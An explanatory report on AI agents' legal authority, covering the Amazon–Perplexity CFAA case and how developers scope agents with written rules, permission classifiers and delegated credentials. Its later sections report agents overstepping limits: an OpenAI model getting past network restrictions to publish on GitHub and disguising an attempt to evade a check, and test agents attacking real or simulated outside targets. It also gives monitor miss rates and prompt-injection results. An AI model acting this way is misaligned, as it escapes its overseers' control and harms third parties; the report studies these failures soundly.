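A website can object to an AI agent while the user still wants it to act. Suppose the Lisbon user's airline forbids AI agents in its terms, and her agent logs in to her account to buy the ticket. The airline is not the principal, so it cannot revoke the agent's authority to act for her. It can only withdraw permission to use its own computers. The legal dispute is about whether an agent needs the airline's permission as well as hers, or whether her right to use the site already covers anyone she sends.

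### Access and authorisation

American courts have considered this question mainly under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking statute. According to *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, a note by the law firm Cooley, a company suing under the Act must prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer, without authorisation or beyond it, and obtained information by doing so. It must also prove that it lost at least $5,000 within a year.

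Who accessed a computer is a separate question from whether that person was authorised to do so. A defendant who never accessed the computer wins the case even if no one gave permission.

### Power Ventures and the safe-deposit box

In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit decided a case in which users had allowed a company to use their Facebook accounts but Facebook had forbidden it. Power ran a site where people could see their accounts on several social networks in one place. In 2008 it used the accounts of consenting Facebook users to promote itself to their friends. Facebook sent Power a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its IP address, but Power switched to other addresses and continued.

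The court accepted that Power could at first have reasonably taken the users' consent as permission to use Facebook's computers, but not after the letter. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarises the rule as allowing a platform to revoke a third party's access even if users have willingly shared their logins.

The judges compared Power to someone who borrows the key to a friend's safe-deposit box and arrives at the bank with a shotgun. The bank throws him out and bans him. He still has the friend's permission to open the box, but he also needs the bank's permission to enter the building. The result looks obvious partly because the shotgun gives the bank an excellent reason to ban him, but the court's rule doesn't require a reason. The bank would be in the same legal position if it had banned him because it wanted customers to come in person and hear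 about its mortgages.

Five years later, in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court considered whether a user's purpose affects his authorisation. Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He had a valid login, but his department allowed him to use it only for police work. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access. The law firm Ropes & Gray explains that a person exceeds authorised access by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to him, such as restricted files, and not by using permitted information for an improper purpose. The Court treated access as a gate that is either open or closed, so Van Buren's improper purpose did not make his access unauthorised.

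*Van Buren* did not overrule *Power Ventures*. Van Buren had his own login, while Power used other people's, so the Supreme Court did not need to decide whether an account holder can give someone else access. It also left open whether a limit on access must be technical, like a password, or can be a rule in a contract. Both questions matter for AI agents. Kerr's test of whether a delegate is acting for the account holder may still be compatible with the ruling if the delegate's purpose only determines whether the delegate can rely on the account holder's login at all.

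### How Comet shops on Amazon

The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, with an optional agent that the courts call the Assistant. When a user asks it to find something on Amazon, the Assistant takes a screenshot of the page in her browser and sends it to Perplexity's servers. The servers choose the next step and send back an instruction, such as which link to click. Her browser carries it out, and the cycle repeats with the new page. The requests to Amazon therefore come from the user's own computer, inside her logged-in account, although Perplexity's servers choose the steps.

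Amazon also had trouble telling these requests from the customer's own. A browser identifies itself to websites with a short label called a user-agent string. According to Amazon's complaint, quoted in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, the Comet agent sent the same label as Google Chrome, while other browsers with AI agents used their own. Ropes & Gray notes that a separate label would have let Amazon identify and block the agent, which helps explain why Perplexity declined to use one.

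### The letter and the injunction

On 31 October 2025, Kaba, a lawyer for Amazon, told Perplexity to stop disguising its Comet browser and to respect Amazon's decisions about AI agents (*Demand to Cease and Desist*, 2025). According to Kaba, Perplexity had been placing customers' orders through Amazon accounts that it managed itself, and in November 2024 it agreed to stop using agents in the store until the companies had settled on terms. He says that Amazon detected Comet's agent there in August 2025 and tried to block it, and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around the block.

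These are one side's allegations, but they show that Amazon was closely following *Power Ventures*. Amazon could point to an express refusal, a technical block and a defendant that evaded the block and carried on. Kaba quoted the earlier court's warning that "technological gamesmanship" would not excuse a company whose permission had ended. He also cited rulings that count the cost of investigating an intrusion towards the loss a company must show. A large website can therefore probably reach $5,000 just by having its engineers trace the agent.

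Amazon sued Perplexity in November. Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a competing product that undermined its advertising and upselling. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal district court in San Francisco, granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is pending. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered password-protected accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), if a website prohibits AI agents, their continued access may be unlawful even where the user has agreed to it.

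The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and from creating or using Amazon accounts for that purpose. PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* adds that the company also had to destroy the customer data it had obtained, including copies held by its web hosts and other contractors. Perplexity argued that it would lose its lead in AI shopping. According to Courthouse News, Chesney thought the harm to Amazon outweighed this because people could still use Comet on other websites.

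The order never took practical effect. On 17 March, the Ninth Circuit suspended it until the court could hear the appeal (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

McCarthy, a lawyer who writes about automated access to websites, objected that Chesney had missed what was new about the case. In *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?* (McCarthy, 2026), he argued that Comet acts as the user's delegate and doesn't just collect data. This describes the product fairly, but it doesn't distinguish the case from *Power Ventures*, because Power's users had also agreed to let it act through their accounts.

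### The Ninth Circuit's answer

On 4 August 2026 a three-judge panel set the injunction aside after considering only the question of access. The Act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, which means a person, and the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Perplexity is a legal person, but its servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The user was the one who had accessed Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help, so Amazon was unlikely to win against Perplexity. Amazon's claim under California's computer-access statute failed for the same reason, although that statute defines access more broadly.

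The panel distinguished *Power Ventures* because Power's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook. It found *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022) more helpful. In that case, a federal trial court declined to hold a company liable for a browser extension that passively collected data already sent to the user's computer. Comet's agent is more active than that extension because it decides where to click, but the panel thought it mattered more that Perplexity's servers did not contact Amazon's.

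| Software | What contacted the website | Result under the federal Act |
|---|---|---|
| Power's site | Power's own systems | Unauthorised access after Facebook's letter |
| BrandTotal's passive extension | The user's browser | No access by the company |
| Comet's Assistant on a computer | The user's browser, following Perplexity's instructions | Probably no access by Perplexity |

The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favour. If Amazon's theory were right, ordinary people might be committing a crime by shopping with an AI browser. The judges gave little weight to Amazon's evidence of harm, which included the claim that the Assistant might not pick the best product or price. Amazon's cybersecurity concerns did not persuade them.

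The ruling is sensible about criminal liability, but, as Wu objects, it makes a provider's legal position depend on where its software runs. The panel said the result might differ for an agent that had more autonomy or communicated more directly with a website.

The court decided the appeal on the question of access, so it did not decide whose permission prevails. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that the judges asked who had accessed Amazon's site instead of whether Perplexity had authorisation. The user's consent therefore did not override Amazon's refusal. The two never conflicted, because Amazon had refused Perplexity, which was not the one accessing the site. *Power Ventures* still binds lower courts in the Ninth Circuit, and a provider that does access a website can expect the website's operator to rely on that decision.

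The panel expressly declined to rule on tort claims and said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. According to HaystackID, the panel also did not address a separate fraud provision of the Act that Amazon had not pressed on appeal. Because the appeal concerned a preliminary injunction, the judges were only estimating who would win on the evidence so far.

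### The case since August

On 18 August, according to FindLaw, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. The court refused on 10 September. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that this left the August ruling in place.

Amazon then changed its complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the version filed on 21 September relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what its own servers did. If Amazon could prove that Perplexity's servers had contacted the store directly, it would disprove the factual basis for the August ruling.

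Perplexity asked the trial court to dismiss the new complaint. Eslinger (2026), in *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, reported that the judge suggested at a hearing on 20 November that at least one claim, about the actions of Perplexity's own employees, might be viable. The argument that only users accessed Amazon does not apply to such a claim, because an employee who logs in to study or adjust the tool is not a customer shopping.

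In the next decision, at the start of December, the judge trimmed the lawsuit but allowed Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). When deciding whether to dismiss a claim, a judge assumes that the allegations are true and considers only whether they could amount to a violation, so Amazon still has to prove them. The split between devices fits the August ruling, under which the same assistant could be lawful on a laptop and unlawful on a phone if the phone version reaches Amazon by a different route.

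### What websites can fairly ask

Amazon's property argument is the simplest. Amazon owns the servers and pays to run them, and it told Perplexity to stay out. MLex's *Amazon files US suit accusing Perplexity AI of disguising AI agent browser* (2025) quotes the complaint, in which Amazon wrote that using "code rather than a lockpick" made the trespass no less unlawful. Physical shops partly support this argument, since a shopkeeper can usually turn away a customer's assistant even when the customer has authorized the assistant.

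But Amazon had not closed the store to the customer. She may still log in from the same computer, look at the same pages and buy the same kettle. A lockpick opens a door that the owner has locked to anyone without a key, but Comet's user has a key and is using it. For its property argument to work, Amazon has to show that it may admit her only if she does the clicking herself. It may well be entitled to set that condition, but it would then be relying on an agreement with her.

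Amazon has a security reason for such a condition. Kaba cites reports that attackers could take over Comet's agent through a malicious link, and that the agent asked a user for her bank login after reading an obvious phishing email. He also objects that Perplexity's terms gave it broad rights to collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them safe. If a customer accepts that risk, Amazon may suffer too, because it has to deal with the fraudulent orders. This argument justifies excluding insecure agents but not secure ones, so a website that refused every agent except its own would need to explain why the others could not meet its standard.

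The argument that agents should identify themselves is harder to answer. If a website can't tell an agent from a customer, it can't properly investigate a burst of strange orders or warn the customer that software is reading her account. If she later disputes a purchase, the website may have no record that an agent was involved. Perplexity could have identified its agent and still claimed to act on the user's behalf. A human assistant who phones a shop for her employer normally gives her own name without losing her authority.

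A label that lets a website recognise an agent also lets the website block it. Perplexity's reluctance to label its agent makes sense if every website may refuse any agent for any reason, because an agent that identifies itself can then be blocked. A duty to identify agents would be easier to defend if websites could refuse them only on certain grounds.

### What users can fairly ask

Digital Watch's *Perplexity's Comet hits Amazon's policy wall* reports Perplexity's position that an agent inherits its user's permissions. On this argument, a user who is already entitled to compare kettles, read her order history and place an order needs no new permission from Amazon to do so through software.

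People already use software to visit websites. A blind person may use a program that reads a shop's web pages aloud and helps her fill in forms, and nobody thinks the program needs the shop's permission in addition to hers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, supported Perplexity on appeal in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). EFF said after the ruling that users, not Perplexity, operate the tool. If a website's owner could bring a hacking claim because it disliked a browser, it would have a say over what people run on their own computers.

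A user can only delegate what she is entitled to do herself, and some entitlements are personal, so she can't pass them on. A gym member may use the pool every day but can't send her brother instead. A shopping account may be personal in the same way, or it may be like a letterbox, which its owner can ask anyone to empty. This depends partly on what the user agreed to when she opened the account.

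Delegation can also change how much a user makes use of an entitlement. A customer who compares five kettles by hand might have an agent compare five thousand, at the website's expense. The website can limit how many pages any account may request in an hour, whether a person or a program is requesting them. This would stop the excess without preventing ordinary purchases.

Amazon has a commercial interest as well as a security one. The Paypers' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent over shopping access* reports that Amazon's 2025 advertising revenue was more than $68 billion. That business depends on people seeing sponsored products on its pages, so an agent that goes straight to the cheapest suitable kettle is less valuable to advertisers. This is a legitimate business concern, but a weak reason to call the customer's chosen software an intruder.

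### Amazon's block of Muse

Amazon soon faced another agent, Meta's Muse, which launched on 8 September 2026 and shops and handles other tasks for its users. From the evening of 20 September, people who sent Muse to Amazon saw a message that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating the Conditions of Use, to which Amazon's customers had agreed. Bishop (2026) first reported this in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. Constantin reports that Meta had declined a request to remove Amazon from Muse.

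Amazon complained that Meta had never told it Muse would visit the store, that Muse did not identify itself, and that Muse appeared to capture and store customers' passwords. Meta had said at the launch that it kept passwords and payment details in secure storage, where Muse could use them but not see them.

The message relied on Amazon's contract with its customers. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* points out that Amazon's reasons are all complaints about Meta, but the Conditions of Use bind the shopper. Amazon also could not use robots.txt, the file in which a website lists the automated visitors it wants to keep out. On 22 September, Amazon's file asked 99 named agents to stay out, but Meta had published no name for Muse that Amazon could add. Even if it had, software can ignore the file, which is only a request.

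Muse might have been an easier target than Comet under the hacking statute. According to The Paypers, Muse uses a browser on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that usually runs on a company's servers. If Meta's servers contact Amazon directly, the arrangement looks more like Power's than Comet's. Amazon declined to say whether it would sue. The block worked without a lawsuit, and a website that can detect an agent may not need a court to keep it out.

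Contract law could still leave the customer worse off than the hacking claim would have. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where users stand if the provider is not the one accessing the site. A website can close a customer's account or sue her for breach, though a purchase as small as a kettle would hardly justify a lawsuit. Contract claims have been more effective against companies that accepted the terms themselves. Ropes & Gray gives the example of hiQ, which collected public data from LinkedIn. hiQ had some success under the hacking statute, but a trial court later found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against it.

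A shopper who has read Amazon's message and sends the agent again is in a less certain legal position. Amazon has now told her directly that it objects, much as Facebook told Power. But it has not withdrawn her own permission to enter, and the Ninth Circuit regards the agent as her tool. After *Van Buren* and the panel's remarks on lenity, a court is unlikely to treat her as a hacker for using an agent Amazon objects to, though she could more easily be in breach of contract.

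If the Lisbon user's airline blocks the agent with such a message, her instruction to book still stands, because the airline's message is not a manifestation of hers. But her instruction does not imply that the agent may disguise itself and try again, because a reasonable assistant would expect her to care about keeping her account and miles. The agent should tell her about the block and let her make the purchase herself, or look for the same flight from a seller that accepts agents.

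### A right to delegate access

A legislature could settle the conflict by giving users a right to delegate access. A user could then appoint an agent to do anything online that she may do herself, and a website could not refuse the agent merely for being an agent.

European law already has a similar rule for bank accounts. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, adopted in 2015, a customer who can use her account online may have a licensed company start payments from it, even if that company has no contract with the bank. The company has to identify itself to the bank and may not use the customer's data for other purposes. The bank can refuse access if it has objective evidence of fraud or unauthorised use. These conditions cover much of what Amazon asked of Perplexity without giving the bank a general right to refuse access.

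The rule would be hard to apply to shops. A bank holds the customer's own money, while a shop's pages show the shop's goods and advertisements, so the customer has a stronger claim to send an agent to her order history than to the whole catalogue. Licensing every program that buys a kettle would also be excessive. A narrower right might cover the user's own records and purchases, require the agent to identify itself, and let a website refuse it for security reasons if the website holds its own agent to the same standards.

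Amazon's Buy for Me feature sends an agent to other companies' websites, where it identifies itself and lets brands opt out. Amazon is therefore asking Perplexity and Meta to follow a practice it follows itself. But an opt-out leaves the final decision with the website, and if the largest shops all opt out, a user's freedom to choose an agent has little practical value. Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, instead confirmed that Muse could complete purchases through its platform.

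A right to delegate would also need a rule on whether websites may charge for visits by agents. If shops lose advertising revenue because agents ignore sponsored products, they may raise prices for everyone or seek a fee for each automated visit. A small fee that every agent pays, including the shop's own, would be compatible with the right, but a fee high enough to keep out competitors would in effect restore the website's veto.

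## How is an AI agent's scope set in practice, and do agents keep to it?

Courts usually decide what an agent was allowed to do after someone has complained, but a company that builds an AI agent has to decide before it has seen users' instructions. The company can train the model on written rules about unstated permission, add a check that the model's actions must pass before they are carried out, or limit the model's credentials.

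### OpenAI's written rules

In September 2025, OpenAI added rules for agents to its *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* compare an agent to a consultant, who needs the client's "explicit or implicit agreement" on permitted actions, sub-goals and costs. The notes on the December 2025 and August 2026 editions list no change to these rules.

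In one of the Model Spec's examples, a user asks an agent to book a business trip to London on 15–18 March through her saved travel account, with flights from San Francisco and a hotel near Canary Wharf. Before booking anything, the agent lists what it intends to reserve and asks her to confirm it, along with a total budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline that she had not mentioned. The agent would otherwise have had to infer these terms, and if she agrees to them, its implied authority becomes express.

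When an instruction leaves something open, the Model Spec says a model should keep the user's long-term goals in mind but pursue them only in ways "directly stated or logically dictated by the instructions". If a user is having trouble with a colleague, the model may suggest what to say to him but may not message him itself. "Logically dictated" is stricter than the Restatement's "necessary or incidental". For example, a checked bag for the Lisbon user's demonstration equipment is incidental to her flight, but hardly dictated by her instruction.

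OpenAI wants the model to interpret an instruction in light of the user's history and to assume that the user has roughly the preferences of an average, reasonable person. This is close to the purpose-first rule, except that the agent may not exceed an agreed scope, even when doing so seems to be in the user's best interest. It has to ask for a wider scope instead. UNIDROIT's shipmaster could put the cargo on a second ship without consulting the owner, but an AI agent whose agreed scope covered only the first ship would have to wait for an answer.

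The Model Spec also says that when several means would serve the purpose, an agent should prefer the one with the fewest side effects, especially irreversible ones. If a user asks it to clear out old promotional emails, it should offer to archive them instead of deleting them, so that she can recover any she wanted. If her intention is unclear, it should ask before taking a step with serious consequences, but not before a trivial one, because she could get used to approving everything if it asked constantly.

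Under OpenAI's Model Spec, text that a model reads in a web page or file has no authority by default. OpenAI relaxed this in October 2025, so models may sometimes give relevant tool output implicit authority if doing so fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. For example, an agent could follow a hotel's instructions for completing a reservation form. The exception is sensible, but it depends on the model recognising when an outsider's instructions conflict with the user's. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the spec.

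### Permission prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask the user by default before running a command or changing a file. This is close to the ask rule and has the same weakness when the user is tired. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off.

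Users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presents for approval. Some of those rejections probably concern the quality of the plan rather than permission, but the difference suggests that people think harder about one question covering a whole task than about the latest in a long series of small ones.

Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous commands at permission prompts, using 1,053 paid testers whom a research vendor recruited for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated alternative to permission prompts, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

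Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users. That doesn't easily explain why they became less careful as the session went on, since they had little at stake throughout.

### A classifier in place of the user

Auto mode became the default on Anthropic's individual and team plans in August 2026. It replaces most of the user's clicks with a classifier, in this case a second language model that decides whether to allow or block an action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the process:

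1. The agent may read files, and edit those inside the current project, without approval.
2. Most other actions, such as running commands or contacting websites, go to the classifier. A quick first pass flags anything doubtful.
3. A slower second pass reasons about the flagged actions and blocks those it considers unauthorised.
4. The agent learns why the classifier blocked the action and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to decide.

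The classifier checks whether the user authorised each action that reaches it. It doesn't use the purpose test, so a connection with her goal is not enough. It treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until she says otherwise. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" (parallel versions of a project) doesn't authorise the agent to delete a batch of them.

Custom still helps set an agent's scope, because the classifier makes exceptions for ordinary steps such as installing software that the project already lists. This resembles the French rule that a general mandate covers only routine matters.

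The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations, because they could persuade the classifier that the user had implicitly approved something. It also withholds the files and web pages the agent has read, which might contain an outsider's instructions. This design fits the legal rule that actual authority comes from the principal's own words and conduct. But the classifier also misses some legitimate evidence. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent looks up which job is hers, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked the job up or guessed.

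Anthropic measured the classifier's errors on three sets of actions.

| Actions tested | Error | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 from employees' ordinary work | Blocked a harmless action | 0.4% |
| 52 real ones that went beyond what the user wanted | Allowed the action | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | Allowed the action | 5.7% |

Seventeen percent of 52 is about nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly counted something the user had said or done as consent. In some cases, the user had approved a similar action once before. Judge Robbins objected to the same kind of inference, from small orders to a large one, in the *Hot Stuff* case.

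BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review* describes a stress test focused on unclear permission, with 128 scenarios based on four maintenance tasks, such as cancelling a job or restarting a service. The scenarios vary in how specific the request is, how much an error could affect and how risky the action is. They also place things the agent may touch next to things it may not.

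Claude Sonnet 4.6, running in auto mode, took 253 actions in the test. A second Claude model classified 142 of them as exceeding the agent's authority, and people helped verify its classifications. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142 actions (81%). It also blocked 22 of the 111 actions classified as within the agent's authority.

The published rates imply that 51 of the 115 missed actions never reached the classifier, presumably because auto mode treats some kinds of action as routine. A better classifier would not have caught them. BestHub points out that the stress test's 81% does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, since Anthropic used overreaches from real work and the stress test targets borderline cases. The higher figure is more relevant to a user who says "cancel my job" when several jobs have similar names.

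An agent can also exceed its scope by following a stranger's hidden instructions. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 such attacks ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, which includes an automatic check, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a comparable check. With the checks off, the rates were 0.09% on average for the Claude models and 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the check made a much larger difference for GPT-5.6 Sol. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, and OpenAI has since updated its check.

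### A credential for one task

Auto mode works on the user's side, so it doesn't show an airline or hotel what she permitted. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a credential that limits the agent and shows those limits to the services it visits. The credential identifies the agent and the user, lists what the agent may do, and carries a cryptographic signature so that a service can check that it is genuine. The design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, standards that many websites already use for logins and shared access.

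In South and colleagues' example, a user who wants an agent to buy a flight could paste her card number into the conversation and tell the agent to stay within a budget, but she would then depend entirely on the model to obey. They would instead have her authorise the agent to buy from particular booking services that store her card securely and enforce a spending limit.

For the Lisbon booking, the agent could first draft a record of its scope. The example below uses fields from the Model Spec with invented entries.

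| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Allowed tools | Inbox and calendar, the airline account, one hotel website |
| Latest time | 6 p.m. tomorrow |
| Maximum cost | $1,500 in total |
| Tool constraints | Read the inbox and calendar but change nothing; buy tickets but spend no miles |
| Additional details | Conference on 12–14 May; ask before adding an extra night |

The booking then goes through these steps:

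1. The user reads the draft, corrects it and approves it.
2. Software translates the approved scope into rules that a computer can apply, and a login service signs a credential containing them.
3. The agent sends the credential to the airline with an order for the $780 flights. The airline checks the signature, the expiry time, the permitted action and the price, and then charges the stored card.
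4. The agent asks a second agent to book the hotel. It passes on a narrower credential, which covers one room on the conference dates for at most the remaining $720 and gives no access to her inbox.
5. The second agent books a room for $540. If it tried to add a $300 spa package, the price would come to $840 and the hotel's website would refuse the order.
6. Both credentials expire at six o'clock the next day.

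The budget works only if someone keeps a running total. If both credentials allowed spending of up to $1,500, the agent could spend $3,000 without failing any check, because neither the airline nor the hotel would see the other's charge. The second credential in the example avoids this by allowing only what is left of the budget, but an agent that books several things at once would need a single payment service to keep the total.

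Software that translates the scope into rules also has to determine what is incidental to the trip before anyone knows what will come up. Suppose the airline charges $60 for a checked bag and the credential permits only "tickets". A human assistant could consider whether the user needs the bag, but the airline's computer would refuse the sale. If the credential permitted "travel purchases", the computer would allow the bag, but also lounge access and a seat upgrade.

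*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) identifies a related weakness in ordinary tokens, whose contents stay fixed once a service issues them even though agents can come up with actions that nobody listed. The paper proposes limiting the resources an agent can reach instead of listing every operation, for example by letting it edit proposals but not budgets. The system would check the permission again at each request, including conditions such as whether the agent is inside the company's network. When one agent delegates to another, the permission could only get narrower.

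Formal proofs support the design, and its speed was measured on large artificial data sets. The proofs concern whether the system correctly enforces the permissions it holds, not whether those permissions match what the user meant.

A credential can also list what the agent is unable to do. South and colleagues imagine a text-only agent that logs in to a medical portal as a physician and bases a diagnosis on the written records, without the specialist's video assessment in the same file. If the credential disclosed this limitation, the portal could ask a person to watch the video. They also suggest separate credentials for a user's work and private life. Services could then refuse to let information pass between the two, which would enforce some of Nissenbaum's norms without relying on the agent's judgement.

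The user can instead approve each purchase. OpenAI's *Release notes* from November 2026 describe ChatGPT Wallet, which shows her the merchant, items, total and card before an agent pays. She confirms with her face or fingerprint, which gives the agent express authority for that exact purchase, and the agent never receives the real card details. This is still a permission prompt, but people may read it more carefully because most of them buy flights much less often than Claude Code runs commands. The listed details do not include offers the agent rejected, so she could still approve the $1,420 Lisbon trip without learning that another site charged $1,390.

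### Overreach in real sessions

It is hard to measure how often agents exceed their scope in ordinary work, because someone has to notice and then decide what the user wanted. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model scored how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A harm score of 7 out of 10 was equivalent to deleting records from a live database.

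Harm that the user had not explicitly requested, at that level or above, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Flagged sessions are presumably much worse than average, so these rates don't apply to all sessions. The comparison between modes is also uncertain, because users chose their own mode and may have preferred manual approval for riskier work.

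Some overreaches came from agents trying too hard to help. When an Anthropic employee asked for read-only access to billing data, Claude tried to assign a role that would have provided it but also gave full administrative control. Auto mode blocked the assignment.

### "Only to Slack"

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model the company built to work alone for very long periods. During an internal test, the model found a faster way to train a small language model, a task on which researchers compete publicly. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the competition's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a public website for sharing code. The model spent an hour getting past the restrictions meant to keep it off the public internet, then followed the competition's instructions.

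This is an easy case under agency law. The word "only" in OpenAI's instructions excluded GitHub, and an outsider's instructions cannot override the principal's. The restrictions were further evidence of what OpenAI wanted. The competition's custom might have implied permission to publish if OpenAI had not specified where to post.

OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but that could not make the method private again, because other participants had already seen it and used it in their own record-setting entries.

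Earlier models received the same conflicting instructions and also tried to submit the results, but gave up when they met the restrictions. So their restraint came partly from a lack of persistence or skill. Technical barriers that stop one model may not stop its successor, even if both understand their instructions equally well.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. When an automated check stopped it, it disguised its next attempt and stated that it was doing so to avoid the check. OpenAI concluded that approving actions one at a time was no longer enough, because each action can look acceptable on its own even when the whole sequence does not.

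OpenAI paused access to the model. It trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. When OpenAI replayed a small number of earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and it judged all the missed actions to be of low severity. In the several weeks since restoring limited access, it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

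### The British tests

In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models. The agents had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In 10 runs, UK AISI found 19 cases of agents acting outside the limits of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol for two, both in the same run. These counts imply that Mythos 5 exceeded its scope in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (about 3%).

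Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that agents in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) targeted real people and organisations on the live internet. According to OpenAI, the task named the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits. AISI had given them internet access to download tools, but had not explicitly told them how they could use it. The institute considers this a possible cause of the incident.

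The omission helps explain the agents' conduct but is a weaker excuse for it. An agent that has to attack a simulated network can reasonably infer permission to download software to do so, but not permission to attack strangers. UK AISI could not have given that permission on the strangers' behalf anyway.

The testers had also switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking. Willison wrote on his blog that this and the open internet connection made the result "entirely unsurprising". Neither model is sold in the configuration UK AISI tested, so the rates do not apply to commercial products. They do indicate how much those products may depend on safeguards outside the model.

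On 28 September, UK AISI published results for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newer model. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* explains that UK AISI chose difficult challenges that earlier attempts had failed to solve. Internet access appeared to be available by accident, and Astra attacked simulated open source projects outside its assignment. Other language models generated the responses to everything Astra did, so it could not reach a real network.

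A simulation like this lets researchers observe dangerous behaviour without endangering anyone and test different models in the same situation. UK AISI's result is evidence of what Astra tends to do when an authorised approach keeps failing and an unauthorised one seems available. It doesn't estimate how often Astra attacks anyone in ordinary use, which also depends on how often users give it such tasks and whether the safeguards are on.

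The model may also notice that it is being tested. It might then behave better than usual because it expects to be watched, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. The second possibility would make the result less alarming, but the model would still be breaking its rules, since the Model Spec requires models to act as if side effects were real even when they are probably in a simulation.

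OpenAI reports that, in its own tests, Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from the company's internal use of Codex, its programming agent, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that a model's awareness of being tested limits what such results show. Socket adds that flags for searching for credentials became more frequent, although the total number of flags fell.

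Both sets of results can be right, because Codex tasks are mostly routine and UK AISI selected hard ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 990 of 1,000 tasks are routine and 10 are hard ones like UK AISI's. If the older model exceeds its scope in 2% of the routine tasks and 10% of the hard ones, it does so about 21 times, once in a hard task. If the newer model does so in 1% and 30%, the total is about 13, with three in hard tasks. The newer model would then exceed its scope less often overall but more often in the kind of task where outsiders are likely to be harmed.

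## How does a revocation reach a running agent?

When the Lisbon user writes "stop", her agent's authority ends as soon as the agent has notice of the message, but the software may keep running. To stop the booking, the revocation has to reach the model that chooses the next step, the services that accept the agent's credentials, and any other agents working on part of the task. It may reach some of these and not others. For example, the model may stop while a second agent books the hotel, or the airline may reject the agent's token while the model, which hasn't read the message, looks for another way to pay.

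### A token that outlives its revocation

Suppose the agent uses a token that is valid for 60 minutes, and the user revokes its access after five.

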